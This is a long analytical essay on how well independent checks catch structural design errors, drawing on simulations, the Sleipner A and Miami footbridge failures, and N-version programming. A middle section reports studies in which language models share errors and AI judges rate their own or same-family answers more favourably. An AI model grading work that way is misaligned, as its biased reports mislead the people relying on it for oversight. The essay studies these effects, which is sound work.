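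The 73 per cent depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, the designer treats a beam's depth as reasonable if it is within 50 per cent of the correct depth, so the designer's judgement is always centred on the right answer. A real designer who misunderstood the loads would also misjudge what depth is reasonable. The model also assumes that events are statistically independent and that the designer never skips a step. The loads are given at the start, so the designer can't forget one, such as the weight of a water tank.

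Stewart set out to model slips, such as arithmetic mistakes, and recognised that such a model gives only an indication of how human error affects a design. It is more useful for comparing ways of controlling errors than for predicting their number. Designers also vary widely in how often they make errors. Stewart had no measurements of this variation for the tasks in the model, so he used a figure from studies of nuclear plant operators. By that figure, a designer near the careless end of the range makes errors nine times as often as one near the careful end.

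### What a second check adds

If a design contains *n* errors and a check has a chance *e* of finding each one, the check leaves *n*(1 − *e*) errors on average. With five serious errors and a 0.7 chance of finding each, an average of 1.5 errors remain. A second, independent checker with the same chance of finding each error reduces that average to 0.45.

Nobody wants a building with an average of 0.45 serious errors, so the chance that none remain is more informative. One check finds all five errors with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. With two checks, each error has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of escaping both, so the chance of finding all five is 0.91⁵, or about 62 per cent. A third check would raise it to 87 per cent. The results are very sensitive to the efficiency:

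| Chance of finding each error | Errors left after one check | Errors left after two checks | Chance of a clean design after one check | Chance of a clean design after two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.45 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 8% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 17% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 59% | 95% |

A single check that finds 90% of errors leaves fewer errors than two checks that each find 60%, and it may cost less. Two checks that each find 30% will almost never leave a design free of errors, even though the project file will contain two signed certificates.

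Stewart and Melchers also simulated the design of a steel rafter, one of the sloping beams that hold up the roof of a typical warehouse. In their model, checking efficiencies between 0.6 and 0.9 did most to increase the structure's reliability, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures due to human error. The range of 0.6 to 0.9 is where checking helps most in the model, not the share of errors that engineers catch, and a real check could fall well below it.

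The finding about two checks also comes from a limited task, the design of a single rafter. As with Stewart's concrete beam, the designer follows a known sequence of steps, and a checker who repeats them carefully has a fair chance of finding any slip. Two checks may find a smaller share of the errors in the design of a whole building, where the serious mistake could be in how the members fit together or in a load that nobody listed.

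*Optimization of Structural Design Checking* extended the rafter example to examine how much checking is worth its cost. The model included the costs and risks for designers with and without insurance. The best strategy was a thorough self-check followed by an overview check. An independent check was also necessary only if the designer expected the consequences of failure to be catastrophic.

This result roughly supports reserving outside checks for the structures that could do most harm, as the Eurocode's consequence classes do. It gives less support to National Highways' rule that even a small bridge should have a comprehensive check, though a rafter is simpler than most bridges. It also depends on how many errors a self-check and an overview check find, and the evidence on self-checking came from students. If practising designers are worse at finding their own errors than assumed in the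 model, an independent check would be worthwhile for more structures.

The arithmetic for repeated checks assumes that every error is equally likely to be found, so it can overstate what a second check achieves. In Stewart's concrete beam example, 76 errors per 1,000 beams remain after the first check. If a second check removed the average 73 per cent of these, about 20 would be left. But if it again removed 87 per cent of the calculation errors, 30 per cent of the look-up errors and so on, about 41 would be left, because most of the remaining errors are the kind the check rarely finds. The second check would then remove only 46 per cent of the errors, even though the checker is just as good. Two checkers who tend to make the same mistakes would leave even more errors.

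### A later model, and the effect of experience

De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, built a newer simulation of the design of a concrete beam in a Dutch office building. Without any checks, 78 per cent of the simulated designs had no errors in the amount of reinforcement at the top of the beam. Self-checking raised this to 85 per cent, and a superior's check then raised it to 89 per cent. The self-check therefore corrected 7 of every 22 flawed designs, or about a third, and the superior's check 4 of the remaining 15, or about a quarter.

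These shares are far below the 73 per cent in Stewart's model, partly because Stewart counted separate errors and de Haan and colleagues counted whole designs. The designer in the Dutch model also gives up after two attempts at correction and carries on with the wrong value, whereas Stewart's designer keeps recalculating until successive results are similar. Both rules are plausible, and the choice between them can greatly change the modelled efficiency.

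The superior's check looks much better when measured by safety. For an experienced designer, it reduced the calculated chance of failure from 1.1 to 0.3 in 1,000 for a beam in a frame, and from 5.2 to 1.0 in 1,000 for a single beam. In *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering*, the thesis behind the model, de Haan (2012) put the improvement from supervision at a factor of about 2.4 to 4.0. The check corrected only a quarter of the flawed designs, but it made such a difference because it nearly eliminated the designs with the least steel. Using too much steel is also an error, but usually a much less dangerous one.

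Experience made less difference. It raised the share of error-free designs from 89 to 92 per cent but did not reduce the number of beams with dangerously little steel. De Haan and colleagues attributed this to the task, which was fairly simple and needed little engineering knowledge, and expected a more complicated task to give different results. That seems right, because experience should matter most when a checker has to recognise an unfamiliar way for a structure to fail, and a standard office beam has few unfamiliar ways to fail.

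The Dutch model draws on earlier work rather than new measurements of checking. Its basic error rates come from a general method for studying human reliability, and de Haan and colleagues halved them after comparing them with Stewart's values for design tasks. The sizes of its calculation errors follow Melchers's research from the 1980s. If the Australian figures are wrong, some of that error will be in the Dutch model too. De Haan and colleagues describe the underlying probabilities as quite subjective and say the results are useful only for comparing one design process with another.

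### How engineers say they find errors

Interviews can show how checkers find errors, which the simulations leave out. Hanson (2021), in *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, drew 145 pieces of information about errors from interviews with 35 structural engineers and sorted the engineers' strategies into eight categories. The categories include comparing two results, using a rule of thumb, checking the inputs to the analysis, and trying an extreme value to see whether the answer changes as it should.

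STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) gives counts by strategy for 87 cases, made up of 67 instances from Hanson's earlier work and 20 common problems. Engineers used comparison in 23 cases, previous experience in 22, rules of thumb in 7, and a mental picture of the load path in 5.

These counts don't show that comparison finds more errors than a rule of thumb. Engineers may use comparison more often, and an interview can only cover errors that somebody eventually noticed. But comparison has a practical advantage over experience because a firm can teach it. A first-year engineer can check the computer's answer against a hand calculation or a second program. Hanson recommends that training in quality control draw heavily on comparison, and that designers share responsibility for it with reviewers.

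The interviews also give some support to the British practice of having the checker build a separate model. A checker who only reads through the designer's calculation has to judge whether each line looks right, while a second calculation produces a number that should match the first, and a mismatch is hard to ignore. The interviews don't show how much this improves checking efficiency.

### What a better trial would need

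None of this reliably shows what share of errors checkers find in ordinary practice. The 0.7 in the worked example is an assumption. The best evidence comes from short tasks in the 1980s, when engineers did more by hand, and the later simulation drew on that evidence. Software has since removed many of the arithmetical slips that those studies measured, but a designer can now make a mistake in the model itself and get hundreds of pages of correctly calculated results from it. Research has advanced since then, but Ren and colleagues found in their review that it centres on modelling the effects of errors and identifying their causes.

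A modern trial should begin with a complete project for a small building, including the client's brief, the ground report, the computer model and the drawings. The researchers should plant errors that engineers have made on real projects, including slips, wrong inputs, omissions and mistakes of concept. They should report the share found for each kind, because checkers could have a high average and still miss every mistake of concept. They should also weight each error by how much it reduces the structure's safety.

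Some of the checkers should receive a design with no planted errors, and none should know how many errors to expect. Otherwise, a checker could do well by questioning everything. The trial should also count false alarms, because on a real project they take time and make designers less willing to listen. Checkers should have a realistic fee and deadline, and the trial should randomly assign them to different checking methods. For example, one group might review the designer's calculations while another builds its own model. Researchers could later use the same designs to test how well people check AI-written plans.

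Experiments on software suggest that the checking method affects which faults people find. People who read the code found more faults in the connections between parts of a program, while those who ran tests found more faults in its control flow, the order in which its steps run. The readers also gave the most accurate estimates of the share of faults they had found. Structural checkers should make the same estimate at the end of a trial, because a checker who has found half the errors but believes they are nearly all of them will sign the certificate too soon.

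A trial comparing two checking methods would need a manageable number of engineers. Suppose one method finds 70 per cent of errors and the other finds 80 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 290 attempts to find an error with each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With ten planted errors per design, that means 29 engineers for each method, or 58 in all. The trial would actually need somewhat more, because a careful engineer tends to find more of all ten errors, so the ten results are not independent. At three days each, 58 engineers would spend a total of 174 working days, which would cost little compared with a collapse.

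Firms could also estimate this share from real designs, without planting errors, by having two people check the same design separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first checker finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second checker has found two-thirds of the first checker's errors. If the second checker also found two-thirds of all the errors, the design contained 15, and the two checkers together found 14. The estimate of 15 will be too low if both checkers easily found the obvious errors and neither had much chance of finding the subtle ones, so a firm should treat it as a minimum.

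## When does a second check add little?

A second check adds little when the second person is likely to miss the same errors as the first. A shared error is one that a designer and a checker, or two checkers, both make or both miss for the same reason.

In the two-storey office, a checker who accepted the designer's list of loads would miss the water tank too. If both used the same analysis program, a fault in it would give them the same wrong forces. They might also both follow a design code whose formula overestimates the strength of a joint, or have the same gap in their training.

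### The arithmetic of shared errors

In the earlier example, each check had a 0.7 chance of finding each error, whatever the other check found, so two checks missed 9 per cent of the errors. Suppose instead that neither checker can find a fifth of the errors, and that each independently finds 87.5 per cent of the rest. Each check still finds 0.8 × 0.875 = 70 per cent of the errors, so testing either checker alone would not distinguish this case from the earlier one. But two checks now miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125, or 21 per cent, of the errors.

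| Number of checks | Errors left, no shared errors | Errors left, a fifth invisible to all | Chance of a clean design, no shared errors | Chance of a clean design, a fifth invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 62% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% | 87% | 32% |

The last two columns are for a design that starts with five serious errors. With shared errors, the third check adds almost nothing, and even a hundred more checks would leave two-thirds of designs with a serious error.

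Comparing the two checkers' lists would not expose the problem. Out of 100 errors, each checker finds 70, and about 61 appear on both lists. The overlap method estimates the total at 70 × 70 ÷ 61.25 = 80. The checkers have found 79 between them, so the firm would think about one error remained when there were really 21.

A weaker second checker could be more useful if they have different blind spots from the first. Someone who finds only 40 per cent of errors, but is as likely to find those the first check missed as any others, would cut the errors remaining from 30 per cent to 18 per cent. Someone who finds 70 per cent but shares some of the first checker's blind spots would leave 21 per cent.

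### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was to be a North Sea gas platform standing on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991 its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger so that the deck could be floated into place above it. This put the walls under more water pressure than they would face in service. About 5 metres short of the planned depth, a wall failed, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The 22 people on board escaped, but the base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

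The base was a cluster of 24 large cells with small triangular shafts called tricells in the gaps between them. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater, which pushed hard on their walls. The wall that failed separated a tricell from one of the platform's drill shafts. The designers had underestimated the forces that wall would have to resist and overestimated its strength.

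The demand came from a finite element analysis, in which software divides a structure into small blocks, calculates the forces at certain points and estimates the values in between. The model had 23,000 blocks, but only four across each tricell wall. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study based on internal reports and interviews with the engineers, reports that there had been six until the team filled in the tricells' corners to shorten the walls. With so few blocks, some of them distorted, the model gave poor estimates of shear, the force that tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. Statoil, the oil company that had ordered the platform, found that the calculated shear was only 53 per cent of the correct value (*Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991).

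The wall's shear capacity was calculated from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, which overestimated how much compression along a wall helps it resist shear. By the code's formula, the wall should have held until the water was 120 metres deep, more than the required 105 metres (70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5). It failed at about 65 metres. On these figures, a checker who had calculated the shear correctly but used the same code would still have passed the wall.

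The reinforcement was also badly arranged. Stirrups, the bars that tie the two faces of a wall together, stopped just below where the wall failed. Steel bars with a plate at each end crossed the corner of the tricell, but they were only about a metre long, and the crack ran around their ends. Collins and colleagues, whom the structural design firm had hired to study the failure, calculated that either continuing the stirrups or making the bars half a metre longer would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water, still well short of 105 metres.

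### What the verifiers did

Norwegian regulations required an independent third party to take part in quality assurance. Statoil hired the firm Veritec and chose which documents it would review. Even so, Veritec came close to identifying the problem. It expressed concern in its reports that long, narrow blocks could make the analysis inaccurate.

The design team asked two of its own consultants to look into the distorted blocks. One found that checkers had approved similar blocks for an earlier platform, Gullfaks C, though those were in the domes on top of the cells. The team's software handbook reported good results for blocks skewed by up to 45 degrees, and those in the tricells were skewed by only 13 and 26 degrees. But those results didn't address the concern that blocks were too long for their width. The consultants had some of the blocks elsewhere corrected and left those in the tricells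 unchanged, and neither Veritec nor Statoil objected.

The engineers checked some places by hand, but they relied on the software to identify the critical ones. The software had underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, so it did not identify the ends of the tricell walls as critical. The manual checks therefore missed the same places as the analysis they were supposed to check.

Veritec had done the main analysis for earlier platforms, using a different program. For Sleipner A, Norwegian Contractors did the analysis in-house for the first time, and Veritec only reviewed the results. After the platform sank, the research institute SINTEF repeated the calculations with other software and found the mistake in the calculated shear. Repeating them before construction would probably have found it too.

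Wackers disputes that there was any error. No rule prohibited the distorted blocks, experienced engineers considered them, and each decision looked sensible at the time. That is a fair defence of the engineers, but it makes the case more worrying for anyone relying on checks. The wall was too weak, yet the reviewers approved the design because they judged it by much the same standards as the designers.

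### What a hand calculation would have shown

An engineer could have found the correct shear without software. The water pushes evenly across the width of the wall, and the wall is symmetrical, so each end carries half of the total push. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, notes that halving the total gives the exact shear.

At a depth of 65 metres, the water pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. In NAFEMS's simplified model the wall is 5 metres wide, so the force on a strip one metre high is about 3,250 kilonewtons, and the shear at each end is about 1,600. The computer analysis would have given about 860, or 53 per cent of the correct value. The hand calculation wouldn't have corrected the design code's formula for strength, but an engineer who found nearly twice the expected shear would have had good reason to examine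 the joint.

The replacement's designers went back to hand methods because correcting the software would have taken too long and each day without gas was costing perhaps a million dollars. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole base and the builders had finished most of it.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same specification

Sleipner A is a single case, chosen because it failed, so software provides a better test of whether people working separately make different mistakes. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams independently write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

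*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

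Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million tests, and on two of those tests eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, more than one would have failed on only about 126 tests.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Some of the faults made by only one programmer were slips, such as typing the wrong index in a list, while the shared faults tended to be conceptual mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Using programmers from two universities did not help, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both. If structural engineers are similar, a second checker will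 be more useful against a wrong bar size than against a failure mode that neither engineer considered.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students rejected the experiment, arguing that the programming was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much variety. In their own study, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed from six programs before acceptance.

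In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, and that their critics never tested for this statistically. They also pointed out that the rival study's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs, written by a process close to the critics' own, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

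Knight and Leveson made the stronger case about independence, but they never concluded that extra versions were useless. The average program failed on 0.0007 of the tests, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed about 600 times less often. Critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong answers were different. This matters for design checks because two engineers who got different wrong answers would notice that something was wrong.

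### Seeing the first answer

A checker who sees the first person's answer can also repeat that person's mistake. Some of the clearest evidence comes from fingerprint examination, where the second examiner has often known what the first one concluded. After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, an FBI examiner matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed, but the print was someone else's.

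The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues used that case in a 2006 experiment with five experienced examiners. They showed each examiner a pair of prints and said it was the FBI's mistaken match, but it was a pair that the same examiner had judged to be a match about five years earlier. Three of the five now said that the prints did not match, and a fourth couldn't decide. But in a larger 2009 experiment by Glenn Langenburg and colleagues, experts who received a suggested conclusion became more cautious and made fewer errors, while novices were more easily led into mistakes.

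People can also be led by a computer's answer. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. They chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time, and the most experienced 46 per cent. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done unaided.

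None of these people were checking structures, and a calculation leaves less room for suggestion than a smudged fingerprint. But deciding what to put into the calculation takes judgement, which supports CG 300's ban on exchanging calculation sheets. Someone checking an AI-written plan could similarly write down the main loads, or a rough estimate of the answer, before opening the plan.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

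Language models, the AI systems that produce text and code, have made it very easy to produce extra versions and extra checks. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that a model can write them. Whether this works depends on how often different models are wrong on the same cases.

Language models give the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87 per cent on a test of Colombian law. The best single model got 90.5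 per cent of those questions right. A majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them.

Some of this comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts people too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. As a rough comparison, the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models would never raise that above about 2.6.

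Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on Kohli's measure across three sets of questions. The comparison favours humans, though, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If the models consistently read a sentence differently from people, that counted as a shared error.

Mathematics avoids that problem, but models still fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same competition problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 out of 330, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2 per cent, so testing models in pairs can make a large panel look safer than it is. Seventeen problems is a small number, and newer models may well solve some of them, but better models won't necessarily make more varied mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had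 more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

Most of these studies measured how models answer questions, which is a different task from reviewing a finished design. A checker that would get a calculation wrong on its own might still notice the mistake in someone else's working, or it might accept the wrong answer because it would have given the same one.

### Do AI judges favour models like themselves?

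Developers often use one language model to grade another's work, and errors the two models share can make the grader seem to favour the other model. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. Each judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Some models also seem to prefer work like their own. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did.

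In the medical study, hiding which model wrote each answer did not reduce the judges' bias. Telling the judges which model it was reduced the bias slightly, by about 8 per cent, and removing the scoring guide made no difference. The judges were apparently responding to something in the answers themselves, so taking the designer's name off a plan won't make an AI checker independent.

### What would make an AI checker independent?

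The easiest step is to use a model from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this could help. If two checkers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first term is what both checkers would miss if they were independent, and the second is what their shared errors add. In the example where a fifth of the errors were invisible, *ρ* was 0.58.

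Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using each model's internal activity to infer whether it treated a claim as true. With one method of inference, the average correlation between two models was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. If two checkers each missed 30 per cent of errors and their misses were correlated to the same degree, choosing the second from a different family would reduce the share both miss from about 17 to 14 per cent. For independent checkers, the share would be 9 per cent. If the model from the other family were weaker and missed 40 per cent, the pair would miss about 18 per cent, more than two models from the same family.

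The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was smaller still. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for pairs from different families. Under a second way of reading the models, the different-family pairs accepted more. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. An organisation choosing an AI checker should therefore measure which errors the designer and checker both miss, because it can infer little about these shared errors from who developed the models.

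A second check adds more when it uses a different method, as long as that method doesn't depend on the assumption that might be wrong. The hand calculation for Sleipner A needed neither the mesh nor the software. The firm that reviewed the Florida footbridge built its own computer model but still missed the fatal flaw. An AI checker that reads a plan and finds it convincing has used much the same method as the AI system that wrote it. The check would be more useful if the checker listed the loads from the client's brief, ran them through separate analysis software and compared the totals, and a person confirmed a few results by hand.

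Asking the same question in two opposite ways is another easy method. A model that agrees both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72 must be wrong once, and a checker can see this without knowing the answer. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to prove that some shared errors existed. But the test can't catch a model that rejects the true claim and accepts the false one, because its answers are consistent. The test exposed between 5 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and how the researchers read the models' judgements.

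A physical test depends least on what the designer and checker believe. Full-scale tests of sections of Sleipner A confirmed SINTEF's calculations, and would have done so whatever the concrete code specified. A hospital could similarly test an AI-written plan for moving its records by moving one ward first and keeping that ward's old system running. But people still have to choose what to test. A load test on a floor doesn't show how the building will respond to wind, and a trial on a quiet ward may not show what would happen in the emergency department.

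## Why did the independent review of the Florida footbridge miss the fatal flaw?

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a road where drivers were waiting at a red light. Five people in cars and one construction worker died, and ten others were injured. An outside firm had certified the design 13 months earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the collapse for 19 months. Its report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), is the fullest account of what happened.

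At Sleipner A, the reviewers looked at the faulty analysis and accepted it. In Miami, the reviewer built a separate model with different software but never used it to check the joint that failed.

### The bridge and its end joint

A truss is a frame of triangles. Most truss bridges have two trusses, usually steel, one along each side. The Miami bridge had a single concrete truss down the middle, with the walking deck as its bottom edge, a canopy as its top edge, and 12 sloping or upright members between them. The main span was 53 metres long. The builders planned to add a second span over a canal and a tall mast with steel pipes fanning out from it, to make the bridge look as if it hung from cables. The pipes would reduce vibration but carry none of the load. Because the sloping members had to line up with the pipes, each had a different length and angle. The NTSB found no other bridge like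 it.

Concrete is strong when squeezed and weak when pulled, and a truss has to resist both. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, therefore post-tensioned much of the concrete, using tightened steel rods and cables to keep it squeezed. Because the bridge had only one truss, the failure of a single joint could bring down the whole span. *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (Ayub, 2019), the federal workplace safety agency's report, notes that the university's design criteria had preferred steel and advised against members whose failure would bring down the bridge. The selection committee chose the concrete design mainly for its looks.

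Members 11 and 12 met the deck at the north end of the main span. Member 12 stood upright, and member 11 sloped up from the deck towards the middle of the span at about 32 degrees. Much of the bridge's weight came down through member 11, which pushed outwards as well as down because of its slope. Workers had cast the members on top of the deck after it hardened, so the joint between them was a flat surface. The outward push tended to slide the members along this surface and off the end of the deck. The downward force held them in place through friction, and steel bars crossing the joint added resistance.

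### Too little demand, too much capacity

In FIGG's calculation, the joint's capacity was 0.9 times the sum of the strength of the steel bars and the downward clamping force. Engineers from the Federal Highway Administration repeated the calculation after the collapse. The results, converted to kilonewtons, were as follows:

| | FIGG's design | Federal check |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding force on the joint (demand) | 4,350 | about 8,120 |
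| Strength of the steel bars | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Downward clamping force | 5,480 | 4,300 |
| Capacity | 6,090 | 5,030 |
| Demand divided by capacity | 0.71 | 1.6 |

A joint passes if the last figure is 1 or less. The demands include safety factors and the weight of a crowd, so the actual force on the empty bridge was lower, which may be why it stood for five days.

FIGG overestimated the joint's capacity by misapplying a safety factor. Engineers usually multiply a structure's weight by 1.25 to be cautious. But at this joint the weight also clamped the surfaces together, so multiplying it made the joint look stronger. FIGG also counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there. The federal engineers used the bridge's actual weight to calculate the clamping force, and they recommend that designers use only 90 per cent of that weight.

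The error in demand is harder to explain. FIGG ran four computer models and took the main forces on the joints from two of them. A third model, which covered the complete bridge, gave a sliding force of about 8,850 kilonewtons at this joint, slightly more than the federal figure. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG did not use that result.

FIGG's error in demand mattered more than its error in capacity. Correcting only the capacity gives a demand-to-capacity ratio of 0.87, which passes the joint, while correcting only the demand gives 1.33, which fails it. A checker who calculated the demand independently would therefore have rejected the joint, even after copying FIGG's capacity error.

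The forces FIGG used for member 11 also contained a simple warning. The member sloped at 32 degrees, so it would push sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it pushed down. FIGG's figures were 5,480 kilonewtons down and only 4,350 sideways, because FIGG had taken them from different models. Neither the mast's base nor the second span was in place when the main span went up. Both would have resisted part of the sideways push in the finished bridge, which might have seemed to justify a lower figure.

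Four of the main span's 11 joints with the deck and canopy failed the federal check, including the one that collapsed. The joint at the south end had a worse ratio but thicker concrete behind it. Even the sampling that New York allows could well have exposed the problem. A reviewer who picked three of the 11 joints at random would have had a 79 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, and a sensible reviewer would have started with the most heavily loaded joints.

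### What Florida required

Florida requires an independent peer review for every bridge in its category 2. The footbridge was in that category because it was made of post-tensioned concrete and used ideas that had been in use in the state for less than five years. In Britain, a post-tensioned span of 53 metres would have been in category 3, the strictest.

The Florida reviewer could not have any other role in the project and had to use different software from the designer. The state's manual called for a "comprehensive, thorough independent verification of the original work" and listed ten matters to confirm, including the method of analysis and the design results. The list did not mention the joints, or nodes, of a truss. A firm short of time could have concluded that it didn't need to check them, though it's hard to see how a review of a truss could be thorough without checking whether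 its members would stay attached.

FIGG had planned for another of its own offices to do the review, so its price to the building contractor, MCM, included nothing for an outside firm. On 30 June 2016, state officials told FIGG that a separate firm had to do the review. When FIGG asked for bids, the engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. On 10 August, Louis Berger warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean less effort. The next day it agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten. MCM agreed to cover the cost. The $49,000 reduction was about a quarter of 1 per cent of the $19 million project.

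### What the reviewer did

A single engineer did the whole review, according to Ayub. The engineer modelled the finished bridge, with both spans and the mast, and found too much bending in member 1. FIGG agreed and added hinges to relieve it. The engineer also questioned the high compression in member 2, and FIGG explained that the rods causing it would be tight only while the span was being moved. So the engineer found a real error, but only touched on the construction stages and did not analyse them.

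The engineer reported suggesting an analysis of the joints at the start, but told investigators that FIGG had not agreed to the budget and time it needed. Louis Berger said that its original scope had included the joints, and that it dropped them because of the lower fee and shorter schedule. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the scope in the contract. Louis Berger also told Ayub's team that its contract covered only the finished bridge, but the state and national design rules that applied to the review also required an analysis of the construction stages.

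Ayub puts more weight on the review's failure to check the construction stages, and the NTSB on its failure to check the joints. The joints seem the more important omission. FIGG's model of the finished bridge gave a slightly larger sliding force at the north joint than the federal models of the half-built one, so a reviewer could have found the weakness without modelling construction. A reviewer who modelled every stage but checked only the members would not have calculated the joint's strength.

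Louis Berger signed three certificates. It signed the first, for the foundations, three days before the two firms signed their contract. In the last, signed in February 2017 for the deck and truss, Louis Berger certified that the plans complied with state and federal requirements. A reader could not have known from that statement that Louis Berger had not analysed the joints or the construction stages.

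The state should also have received an earlier certificate when the plans were 90 per cent complete, with a list of the reviewer's comments and FIGG's replies. Officials agreed to accept the 90 per cent plans for the deck and truss without the certificate. They asked for the reviewer's comments on 7 November 2017, the day after workers cast the truss members.

Louis Berger was not qualified either. For complex concrete bridges, the state required a reviewing firm to employ at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience designing such bridges. The state had rejected Louis Berger's application in 2013 because its engineers' CVs did not show enough of this experience. An error in processing the state's records then put the firm on a public list of qualified companies. When FIGG asked, Louis Berger confirmed that it was qualified and cited its listing on the website. FIGG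 did not ask for the state's official letter, and the state did not check its own records of the rejection when the certificates arrived.

### Thirty-seven other reviewers

Besides Louis Berger's engineer, 37 people working for the university, the state, the county and the federal government reviewed the plans that FIGG submitted. But the state transport department described its review as high-level. Its staff did no calculations and did not review FIGG's, partly because the rules already required an independent firm to verify the design. More reviewers of this kind would not have made up for the missing calculation.

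Even so, the state's engineers raised a concern closely related to the flaw. In late June 2016 they sent 22 comments on the early plans to FIGG, and they met with the firm two days later to discuss them. According to the department's draft minutes, the engineers told FIGG to pay particular attention to sliding forces between members at every stage of tightening the rods. FIGG replied that it would verify the stresses at each stage during final design.

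In September, a state reviewer recommended adding blocks of concrete at the ends of the bridge where the truss joined the deck and canopy. The reviewer was concerned about shear lag, the uneven spread of force across a wide slab, which is a different problem from the sliding that destroyed the joint. FIGG decided, based on its analysis, that the blocks were not required and that pedestrians might trip over them.

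FIGG did not have to resolve either point. It had to resolve formal comments before its next submission, but the state had closed the formal round of comments on the early plans in April. The June comments included a note that no response was necessary, and the state never made the September recommendation a formal comment. Extra blocks might or might not have saved the bridge. But FIGG had promised to verify the sliding forces, and a reviewer could have checked whether it had by asking for the calculation for the most heavily loaded joint.

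### Nineteen days of cracks

Workers built the main span in a yard beside the road. On 24 February 2018, as they removed the supports from under it, they heard a loud crack and found cracks at the feet of members 2 and 11. FIGG looked at photographs, said it was not concerned and expected MCM to seal the cracks.

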